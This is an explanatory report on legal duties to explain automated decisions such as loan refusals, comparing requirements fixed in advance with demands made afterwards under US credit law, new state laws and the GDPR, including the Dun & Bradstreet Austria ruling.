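# Explanation requirements for AI decisions, set in advance or demanded afterwards

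## What counts as explaining a decision, and what do "before" and "after" refer to?

Explanation requirements are legal duties to tell people why a decision about them came out as it did. Banks, employers and public agencies now use AI systems to make or prepare such decisions. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The United States has no general right of this kind, but federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. A Colorado statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027 also requires explanations of consequential decisions.

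Some of these duties fix in advance what the explanation must address, while others leave that open until somebody complains or sues. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that this difference may matter a great deal for an AI system but matters less for a person, who can answer new questions as they arise. The report comes from a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

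### What an explanation has to answer

The working group of Doshi-Velez and colleagues uses "explanation" more narrowly than everyday speech does. One can explain how an AI system decides by laying out its general rules, just as one can explain gravity without mentioning any particular falling object. The group instead means an account, understandable to people, of how a decision-maker took certain inputs in a particular case and reached a certain conclusion. The account should let an observer tell how far a human-level factor, such as income or age, determined or influenced the result. In practice, that means answering at least one of three questions.

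- *What were the main factors in the decision?* A list, ideally in order of weight, lets an outsider check that a court considered a child's interests in a custody ruling, or that race played no part in a prosecution.
- *Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* This matters most where a piece of information has both proper and improper uses. The group's example is race in American college admissions, as the law stood in 2017.
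- *Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases alike?* A bank may treat income as decisive, but customers would have reason to distrust a bank that relied on it heavily in one case and hardly at all in the next.

None of the three requires the source code. Nobody asks a human loan officer for a record of the signals passing between neurons, and the group sees no more reason to ask for the flow of bits through a computer. If the legal question is whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can submit the same application again with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, race played a role, and that may be all the law requires. The bank keeps its trade secrets, and the method works even on a system whose internals no one can read. However, the application must contain an entry for race that the investigator can change.

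A company can also disclose its model without explaining its decision. A modern model may hold millions of interconnected variables, and a customer who received all of them would learn nothing about the decision on her loan. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough.

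### A refused loan

Suppose a 61-year-old woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system refuses her based on her income, debts, payment history and a few hundred details of her spending. Her age is not an input. The bank explains in a letter that it refused the loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got it at £45,000. (The figures come from an example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017).) Some months later, she hears that a much younger colleague on the same salary got a loan from the same bank, and she begins to suspect that her age mattered.

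Explanations take time and effort, and society does not demand one for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally expect one when the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is some reason to think it was. The applicant has a fair case for an explanation on each condition: the refusal affected her, the bank can reverse it, and she can point to a similar customer who fared better.

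The letter she already holds is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one decision rather than the system's behaviour in general. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives "Why was my loan denied?" as a typical local question. It compares global explanation, which covers the whole system, to the notice that comes with a medicine. The two can differ, since payment history might matter most across all the bank's customers but hardly at all in her case. To find the local explanation, an analyst varies each of her inputs in turn and sees which ones change the result most.

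The letter also contains a counterfactual, a statement of how the decision would have differed if an input had been different. Wachter and colleagues give it this form: the score was *p* because the variables *V* had the values (*v*₁, *v*₂, …); if *V* had instead had the values (*v*₁′, *v*₂′, …), with every other variable unchanged, the score would have been *p*′. Ideally the altered case is the "closest possible world", the one that needs the smallest change to get a different result. In practice, several altered cases may be more useful than the closest one alone, which might change only the customer's date of birth and not something she can act on, such as her debts.

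A counterfactual of this kind describes how the decision-maker decides, and it can be true whether or not the decision-maker is right about the world. If someone trusts a neighbour more because the neighbour is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, though it has no bearing on the neighbour's honesty. Similarly, the sentence about £45,000 can be true of the bank's system even if the extra income would make no difference to whether the applicant repays.

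Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. The letter is quite useful for getting a better result next time, but it is little help in contesting this refusal. Many counterfactuals can be true of a single refusal, and the bank chose the one about income. Another may be that a customer of forty with the same salary and debts would have got the loan. Since the system never receives anyone's age, that could happen only through a proxy, a recorded variable or combination of variables that carries information about an unrecorded factor. The Harvard group gives shopping patterns as one example.

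A letter can be clear, local and counterfactual in form and still be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drove the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make this measurable for an auditor by treating the explanation as a small model. The AI system takes an input *x* and returns a prediction *ŷ*. The explanation is a rule, *e*ₓ, that takes the same input and returns its own prediction, *ỹ*. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree on the applicant's data and still agree when those data change slightly.

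Her letter implies such a rule: for a customer otherwise like her, refuse below £45,000 and lend at or above it. An auditor can rerun her application at £44,000 and £46,000, then with slightly smaller debts. If the system still refuses her at £46,000, the letter was misleading. The auditor can also measure how often the rule matches the system's decisions, which would let a regulator require faithful explanations in a set proportion of cases rather than all. Nobody expects the rule to hold for customers very different from her. The group compares this to medicine, where the explanation for an elderly, frail patient should also apply to a similar patient who is a little less frail, but not to a young one with cancer.

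The measure covers only the changes that somebody thinks to try. The rule about income could match the bank's system at every income tested, even if spending habits typical of people over sixty counted heavily against the applicant. A perfect result on the income test would therefore neither confirm nor dispel the applicant's suspicion.

### Four meanings of "ex ante" and "ex post"

The Latin terms mean roughly "beforehand" and "afterwards". Writers on AI and law apply them to at least four different things, often without saying which.

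One use concerns the moment at which a person receives information. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, separate explanations that come before an automated decision from those that come after it. Beforehand, they argue, a credit-scoring company can describe only its system: the types of data it considers, the purpose of the score, the effect on interest rates. The reasons for one customer's score have to wait, because there is not yet a decision to explain. (They allow an exception for simple models that a company discloses in full.)

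Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that this distinction "falls apart". Most models are deterministic, so the same inputs to the same model always give the same output. A bank that could fully explain its system could therefore run the applicant's data through it and explain her result before issuing a refusal. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose something similar for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as purchases. The user would see what the agent is about to do, and why, before any irreversible step.

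Selbst and Powles seem to have the stronger argument about the timing of information, though they concede that many current systems are hard to explain in either way. Their point does little to help the refused applicant, because running the bank's model early would give her the same refusal sooner and tell her just as little about age.

Computer scientists use a related pair of terms, ante-hoc and post-hoc, to describe how a model's explanations are produced. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses "ante-hoc" for a model that is interpretable by design and produces its explanation while computing its decision. A post-hoc method explains a finished model and played no part in its design. It often uses a second, simpler model that imitates the first but may not reproduce its calculations, so it is still an open question how far such methods can be trusted.

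Even specialists do not separate the terms "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" from the timing of information. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines them solely by whether the explanation comes before or after the event. By that definition every refusal letter is post-hoc, including one that a bank reads straight off a simple table of points, although computer scientists' usual definition would make that letter ante-hoc.

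Lawyers and economists also use "before" and "after" to distinguish regulation in advance from liability afterwards. Under Local Law 144, for example, an employer in New York City that uses software to screen candidates must have it audited for bias and tell the candidates about it, even if the software has never harmed anyone. A claim for damages, by contrast, is based on harm that has already occurred. Liability need not involve explanation. Under strict liability, as the Harvard group notes, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design.

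The Harvard argument depends on another question, which is when the factors an explanation must address are settled. In the rest of this report, an ex-ante requirement is a rule that fixes those factors before any decision is made. An ex-post requirement is a demand whose relevant factors emerge only after the decision, usually in a complaint or lawsuit. The applicant's question about age is ex post if no rule had required the bank's explanations to cover age. The bank could still have anticipated the question, because many discrimination laws list age as a protected characteristic, and a careful lender might have prepared for it unprompted.

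The refused loan shows how much the four uses can differ. Suppose a rule requires every lender to address income, debts and payment history in its refusal letters. The applicant reads her letter after the decision, but the rule determined long before which factors the letter would address. Or suppose the bank scores customers with a published table of points that anyone can follow. The model is then interpretable by design, and she can work out her result before she applies. Her question about age is still an ex-post demand, and a table with no row for age does not answer it.

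The choice between regulation and liability is also separate from whether the factors are set in advance. A regulator could order banks beforehand to keep records good enough to answer whatever a customer might later ask, without specifying the factors. And if the bank broke the rule by leaving her debts out of the letter, she might sue afterwards over a factor that the rule had named in advance.

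Doshi-Velez and colleagues claim that AI systems can, with relatively few difficulties, give the explanations now expected of people under the law if legislation or regulation makes clear in advance which factors may come up. They expect AI systems to struggle when the factors are settled only during a dispute, because an AI system, unlike a person, cannot refine its explanation afterwards without more training data.

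## How can a rule name the reasons it wants before any decision is made?

Suppose a regulator requires every letter refusing a loan to address income, debts, payment history and steady employment. Two tasks harder than writing that list follow: the bank has to explain its refusals in those terms, and somebody has to check the explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe how this could work.

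### From a list of factors to a tested explanation

The bank first looks for each factor in its data. The refused applicant's file has entries for her income, debts and payment history, but none for steady employment. If the system detects steady employment at all, it does so through patterns in her spending, such as a monthly rail pass and lunches near the same office. The gap between data and factors is wider in medicine. A hospital's system may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient whom a doctor would simply describe as having sepsis.

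To close the gap, the developer needs examples that contain both the raw data and a concept label, which shows whether the factor is present. The bank could use files of past customers whose employment history it knows. With enough of them, the developer can train a program to estimate from spending alone whether a new customer has a steady job. Programs that identify from medical records whether a patient has diabetes already existed in 2017.

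The developer then builds an explanation system to produce the readable rule, *e*ₓ, for each applicant. The Harvard group wants regulators to treat this system as distinct from the AI system that makes the decision. The designer of the AI system tries to make its prediction, *ŷ*, match the real outcome, *y*, which here is whether the applicant would repay. The designer of the explanation system tries to make the rule's prediction, *ỹ*, match *ŷ*, including its mistakes. If the bank wrongly predicts that the applicant will default, a faithful explanation shows how the bank reached that prediction. Keeping the systems separate also means that a specialist firm could supply the explanation system without seeing the inside of the bank's model.

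Finally, an auditor runs the test of small changes on a batch of *n* refusals, which gives the share that a regulator could set a minimum for:

share faithful = (number of refusals where *ỹ* = *ŷ* on the original input and on every altered one) ÷ *n*

If the minimum were below 100%, the bank could use more complex logic for the few customers who need it. The Harvard group adds that a regulator could limit the requirement to certain contexts.

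However, a single overall share could hide a serious problem. If a bank refuses 10,000 customers and 95% of its explanations are faithful, 500 are not. If 400 of those 500 went to the 1,000 refused customers over sixty, only 60% of the older customers would have received a faithful explanation, against almost 99% of everyone else. The test identifies which explanations failed, so a regulator could set a minimum share for each age group, though the bank would have to know its customers' ages.

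Some factors are also much harder to vary than income. To test whether a steady job would have changed the decision, an auditor must alter dozens of spending entries together so that they still look like a real person's account. The Harvard group gives the example of a security system that reads faces. To test it for gender discrimination, someone would need a second face that differs from the first only in gender. The group concedes that this kind of test still needs work, even for factors named in advance.

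### What American lenders must disclose

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. The details are in Regulation B, which a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The statement must give the principal reasons, and a lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or a failed credit score.

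The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If a lender's system scores the age of the applicant's car and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if it seems odd to the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against anyone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. An American version of the applicant's letter could therefore give "income" as a reason and omit the income she would have needed to get the loan.

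The law sets a test, and each lender determines the factors when it builds its scoring system. Both steps come before any decision, so Regulation B is an ex-ante requirement, though no regulator has to foresee every factor. Since age is not an input, the bank would never have to mention it in its letter to the applicant. The bank would have to mention spending at garden centres if that was a principal reason, but not that such spending is more common among older people.

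Lenders also have some freedom in picking the principal reasons. To find the factors on which an applicant scored worst, a lender can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. The CFPB accepts both methods, and any other method with substantially similar results. The two methods can identify different factors, as these invented figures show.

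| Factor | Her points | Average, barely passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Debts | 15 | 28 | 32 |

She falls furthest short on debts when compared with applicants who barely passed (13 points, against 10 for income), but on income when compared with all applicants (25 points, against 17 for debts). The CFPB does not set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In a system with several hundred factors, the choice of method may determine which ones she is told about.

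The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, and lenders who use them properly satisfy the duty. One form lists 23 checkbox reasons, from "length of employment" to "bankruptcy", and ends with a line marked "other". A lender may not just tick the closest reason. If it considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies, it must write "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references" printed on the form.

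The CFPB twice applied these requirements to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) rejected the excuse that a lender's model was too complex to understand. If a complex model prevents a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, the lender may not use it for credit decisions. A note to the circular allows lenders to use post-hoc methods if they can validate the approximations, but the CFPB warned that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. In effect, the bureau was asking lenders to show that *ỹ* matches *ŷ*.

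A second circular, issued in September 2023 and later printed in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024), concerns the sample forms. The CFPB thought that if a model refused someone because of their profession, the lender would probably break the law by ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if the lender sincerely believed that the profession mattered because of future income. Similarly, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to disclose the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

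Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents covered by its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau raised no specific objection to either circular in the notice. It withdrew the documents because it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, planned to cut back its own enforcement, and did not think anyone had relied on the documents enough to justify keeping them. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

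The duty survived because it comes from ECOA, which the circulars only interpreted. Most of what they said also survives in Regulation B, including the requirement to describe the factors actually scored and the warning against ticking the closest box. The main losses are the explicit statement that complexity is no defence and the note about validating approximations, although a lender probably could not describe its factors accurately without some such check. The bigger practical change may be in enforcement, because the CFPB has said it will limit itself to what statutes require, though state attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act.

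The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, none of which alters the duty to give reasons. However, one removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group. An older customer who learns that her spending habits counted against her may now struggle to base a discrimination claim under the regulation on that information. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the amendments gut the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

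### What California and Colorado will require

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's new privacy regulations with Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced an earlier AI law that the state had never put into practice. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover automated decisions about housing, education, employment and healthcare as well as lending, and Colorado's law also covers insurance and public services.

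| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Systems | Those that make significant decisions without real human involvement | Those that make, guide or assist a decision and have more than a trivial effect on it |
| Before the decision | A notice of the categories of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what role people play | A prominent notice that the organisation uses such a system |
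| After the decision | A right to learn how the system processed the person's information, including its parameters and output, and how the business used the result | After an adverse outcome, a plain-language description of the decision, including the system's role |

If a loan officer understands the system's output, reviews it along with the other evidence and has the authority to overrule it, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's still do if the output affected the result.

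Both states name topics, namely the kinds of data, the role of the system and the use of its output, rather than specific factors such as income and debts. California does require a business to commit in advance to categories of information, but a category can be broad. "Transaction data" would cover all the spending details in the applicant's file without revealing that any of them counted against her.

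Colorado also lets people correct inaccurate personal data behind an adverse decision, though not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a customer could have a bank correct its records if it had entered a debt twice, but she could not demand a correction to its estimate that she was likely to default.

### A precise list or an open standard

Legislators could list every factor an explanation must address, or they could set a general requirement and leave the details to courts, as the European Union does with "meaningful information about the logic involved".

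The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this kind of choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour defines "too fast" in advance, whereas a ban on unreasonable speed leaves a court to decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because the legislator must investigate in advance. A standard takes more work to follow and apply, because every driver has to predict what a court will think, and every court has to work it out. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and much the same each time, since the work of writing one is spread over many cases, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

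Loan refusals are frequent and fairly alike, which favours a list of reasons. With a list, the bank knows before it launches the system which concept labels it needs, and an auditor knows what to test. An open standard doesn't give either of them much guidance, because no one can calculate the share of letters that are "meaningful" until somebody decides what the word requires. By the time a court decides, the bank may lack the labelled data to answer in the court's terms, a problem AI adds that Kaplow had no reason to consider.

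The real reason for a decision may not be on the regulator's list. If the bank's system refused the applicant mainly because of her spending at garden centres, the bank could still write a letter that addressed all four listed factors truthfully and never mentioned garden centres. The letter might even pass a faithfulness test if the auditor varied only the listed factors. An auditor who also varied the unlisted inputs would find that removing the garden centre spending changes *ŷ* from refusal to approval while *ỹ* stays the same. This shows that the explanation leaves something out, even if nobody has a name for the missing factor. A regulator who relies on a list should therefore require tests on the unlisted inputs as well.

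Regulation B deals with the same problem by combining a list with a standard. The sample form lets lenders handle ordinary refusals safely and cheaply, while the duty to disclose the factors actually scored covers whatever the form omits. Kaplow also pointed out that a rule need not be crude. A regulator can keep adding factors as new ones turn up, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that companies already know how to adapt to changing standards. But a list always lags somewhat behind the models, and the open duty obliges a lender to disclose a factor like the garden centre before any regulator has thought to list it.

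### One reason, every reason, or the smallest change that works

Even a rule that ensures the reason given is true can leave people badly informed. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in, and either fact alone bars it from public housing. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, was given the rules and the application, and generated an explanation that cited only the assets. The reason was true, and the model cited the correct regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again because of the home.

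The explanation lacks what Arunkumar calls recourse validity. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing the request. The request must stay the same because a student who wants one kind of grant gains nothing from learning that she could have had another. Formally, let *D* be the decision rule, *x* the application, and Δ the set of cited facts that do not define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if *D*(*x*′) is an approval for some application *x*′ that differs from *x* only in facts belonging to Δ.

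A set of facts is a reason if together they guarantee refusal and none of them is superfluous. An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from *every* reason. The family was refused for two reasons, {assets} and {home}, which share no facts, so an explanation that cites only the assets omits the second reason. If all the reasons share a fact, citing every fact in any one reason is enough.

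Arunkumar tested how often this goes wrong in seven rule systems. Three encode US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, and the other four govern access to documents and code or the launching of software. The test set contained 420 refusals, half with several reasons and half with one. Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced 141,750 explanations. Another language model identified the facts each explanation cited. Because the rules are explicit and the possible applications few enough to enumerate, Arunkumar could compute exactly whether those facts allowed a way to avoid refusal. Arunkumar also labelled a sample of 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict as the model's 95% of the time.

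In six of the seven systems, the rules themselves meant that 95% to 100% of refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that would have given recourse. The exception was a system for code repositories, where all the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

When a refusal has several reasons, checking that an explanation is correct does not show whether it gives the person recourse. Arunkumar measured how well various checks separate explanations that give recourse from those that do not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For small open models, checking that the explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason. On refusals with several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all twenty models. Of 17,859 explanations that cited at least one true reason in full, 37% would still have left the person refused.

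Language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct. They rated most explanations correct and scored between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, though a third judge scored only 0.67. An agency that wants a model to review its letters should ask about the outcome, and should first test the model on cases where the agency knows the answer.

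The Harvard group's test would also have flagged the housing letter if the auditor had read the letter as a complete rule. If the family's assets are the whole explanation, *ỹ* becomes an approval when the assets fall below $100,000, while *ŷ* remains a refusal. Regulation B's wording is weaker because a letter can accurately describe the factors a lender considered without implying anything about what would happen if they changed.

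The wording of a legal duty can thus determine whether a truthful letter is any use. There are at least three plausible versions.

A duty to give one reason is the easiest to meet, and it may work well when there is only one reason to give. When there are several independent reasons, it leads people to fix one problem while the others remain. Regulation B is better because it calls for "principal reasons", in the plural, but the advice to stop at about four creates a smaller version of the same risk. If a lender has five independent grounds for automatic refusal and discloses only four, the applicant could fix all four and still be refused.

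Arunkumar found that asking a language model to name every rule behind the refusal raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had much room to improve. The strongest commercial models gained at most 5 points, since they already gave recourse in 92% to 99% of these refusals. However, even those models averaged only 84% when there were four or more reasons. Explanations also grew longer, and most of the small models cited more facts irrelevant to the refusal. The best results came from computing the reasons directly from the rules and having the model put them into words. Three small and mid-sized models averaged 95% that way.

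**The smallest sufficient change.** Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debts who also has either a low income or a short employment history, and an applicant has all three problems. A letter listing every reason would mention all three, but a letter giving the smallest sufficient change would mention only her debts, because lowering them would be enough. The second letter is better if she just wants the loan, but worse if she suspects that the lender has her employment dates wrong, because she would not learn that they had counted.

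A language model cannot reliably find such a change by itself. When Arunkumar asked three models what a person would need to do differently, the results were about as poor as before. Between 81% and 86% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% contained changes that would have worked exactly as written. Giving the models the smallest change that would work raised the second figure to between 30% and 69%, so many explanations still gave bad advice. A deployer would do better to compute the change, print it, and test the altered application in the system before sending the letter.

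Sometimes there is no such change. If Arunkumar treats facts such as citizenship as fixed, between 45% and 86% of the multi-reason refusals in the three benefit systems leave the applicant with nothing they could change to get a different decision. These percentages don't measure how common the problem is, because they count every possible combination of facts equally, and some combinations are more common than others among real applicants. Even so, they show that a duty to state the smallest change needs a provision for people who have none. Those people should learn that no change would help and still get the reasons, in case one is mistaken.

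Applying these numbers to the bank would be risky. Arunkumar studied written rules, whose reasons can be counted, while the bank's system adds up small effects from several hundred details. Nearly all of them might contribute to a refusal, so a letter giving "every reason" would be unreadable. For a scoring system, a regulator might do better to require the principal factors and one change that the lender has run through the system. For benefits with fixed grounds of refusal, there is little excuse for leaving any out.

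## What can a person demand after the decision under current law?

EU law gives a refused customer rights in general terms, and regulators and judges decide what those terms require after someone complains. She has no list of reasons to check her letter against, like the one on the American sample form. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month.

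Two provisions of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, matter most. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

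Article 15(1)(h) gives her the right to find out whether an organisation makes such decisions about her and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process her data, must provide this information. Neither article specifies whether it must cover income, debts, age or any other particular factor.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

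Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the GDPR's preamble, which says people should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi based much of their 2017 argument on this gap. The European Parliament had proposed putting the right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Articles 13 and 14 also require companies to give the same "meaningful information" when they obtain someone's data, usually before making any decision. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a person could learn how a system works in general but had no right to learn why it had refused her.

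Selbst and Powles argued that "meaningful" information must mean something to the person who receives it, and must at least let her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. A general description of a scoring system is little help in contesting one score. They held that the binding articles already amounted to a right to explanation, whatever it was called.

Wachter and colleagues explained the drafting history better, while Selbst and Powles gave a better reading of the right to contest. The text supported both interpretations, so the answer depended on how a court would weigh the drafting history against the law's purpose. The Court of Justice did not decide the question until 2025.

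### Who has to explain a credit score

In the meantime the Court dealt with another obstacle. A German woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied scores to lenders.

On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing, nobody would have owed her a useful answer, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

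Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee simply follows the score. It is less clear whether it applies when the employee gives the score some weight but also studies the rest of the file. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, and many lenders could plausibly say that their practice differs.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

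The Austrian case shows how long it can take a person to get an answer under a generally worded law. A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the Court of Justice calls CK, because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. The company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria made the assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company on 23 October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, but the judges did not think this was enough for her to understand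 how it had arrived at the score.

That decision was final and enforceable, but the company gave her nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, the authority responsible for enforcement, rejected her request to enforce it, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

The judges there noticed something worse than vagueness. The information sent to CK, including the score, showed her as having very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. They appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

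- the personal data used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for instance, a range of ages that all earn the same points).

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check the rest.

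An invented example shows how CK could use this. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet scores people from 0 to 100 on three factors and gives her 80, 70 and 90. With equal weights, her score would be (80 + 70 + 90) ÷ 3 = 80, which is good. If the phone company had received a score of 35, no weighting of these three values could explain it, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, here 70. Dun & Bradstreet would have had to use other data, other values or another kind of formula.

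These requirements are fully ex-post. The GDPR did not mention formulas, intervals or comparison scores when Dun & Bradstreet assessed CK, and the expert chose them only during a lawsuit. They do not seem to have been technically hard to meet, though. A company that assigns values to intervals can read them off a table, and the list suggests that Dun & Bradstreet used roughly this kind of system. The obstacle was that the company was unwilling to disclose the information. The case therefore does not test the Harvard group's claim that AI systems struggle to answer questions their designers did not plan for.

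### What the Court required

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice paused the case while it decided the SCHUFA case. The SCHUFA ruling did not answer the Vienna court's questions, so the Vienna court did not withdraw them. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the order that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to carry out.

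The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", which Selbst and Powles had also focused on. Its sense varies somewhat across the EU's official languages. The Dutch version stresses usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. It then reasoned that the purpose of the information is to enable people to give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. The Court also used recital 71 to help interpret the binding text. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced.

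That largely settles the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, even if the system is complex.

That rules out both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step of the calculation. The formula might well help CK check her score, but it would not count as an explanation by itself, and the Court noted official guidance that companies need not always disclose the full algorithm. The Court neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list.

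The English text of the judgment requires a description that lets the person understand *which* of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand *how* the company used them. The summary is not binding, but its wording fits the rest of the ruling better, since a bare list of data would not explain any procedure.

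National courts may accept counterfactual explanations, but the Court of Justice did not make them compulsory. It said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in the data taken into account would have led to a different result. It did not say which changes a company has to consider or who chooses them.

In CK's case the data apparently included her date of birth and sex. A counterfactual about these would not help her get a phone, since she could do little to change them, but it could show her whether the company had marked her down for her age or for being a woman, which she could contest.

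The 61-year-old who was refused a loan is worse off, even if her bank is in the EU, because her age is not among the data the bank's system uses. If she asks whether her spending worked as a proxy for her age, she can argue from the judgment that she needs an answer to contest the refusal effectively, but the judgment does not clearly oblige the bank to investigate.

### Whether the person can check the explanation

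The Vienna judges had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can tell that the decision was based on it. They worried that a company could otherwise supply false information, which would make the right useless.

The Court answered a narrower question, saying that people can already check whether the *data* about them are correct because the GDPR separately entitles them to see those data. CK could also demand the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet produced for the phone company if she had never received it, because a profile is itself personal data. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the procedure that led to that profile, and any difference between that profile and the much better result it had sent her.

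This helps CK considerably, because she can compare two results that contradict each other. Someone who receives a single account that is consistent but false has nothing to compare it with. The phrase "actually applied" makes a false explanation unlawful, but the Court did not give people a general right to the formula, the intervals or other people's scores, any of which might show that an explanation is false. The applicant also cannot demand that the bank rerun its system with altered data, as an auditor would.

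A court or data protection authority is better placed to check, and the Court of Justice's ruling on secrecy may help them. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The company cannot use secrecy to justify telling the person nothing.

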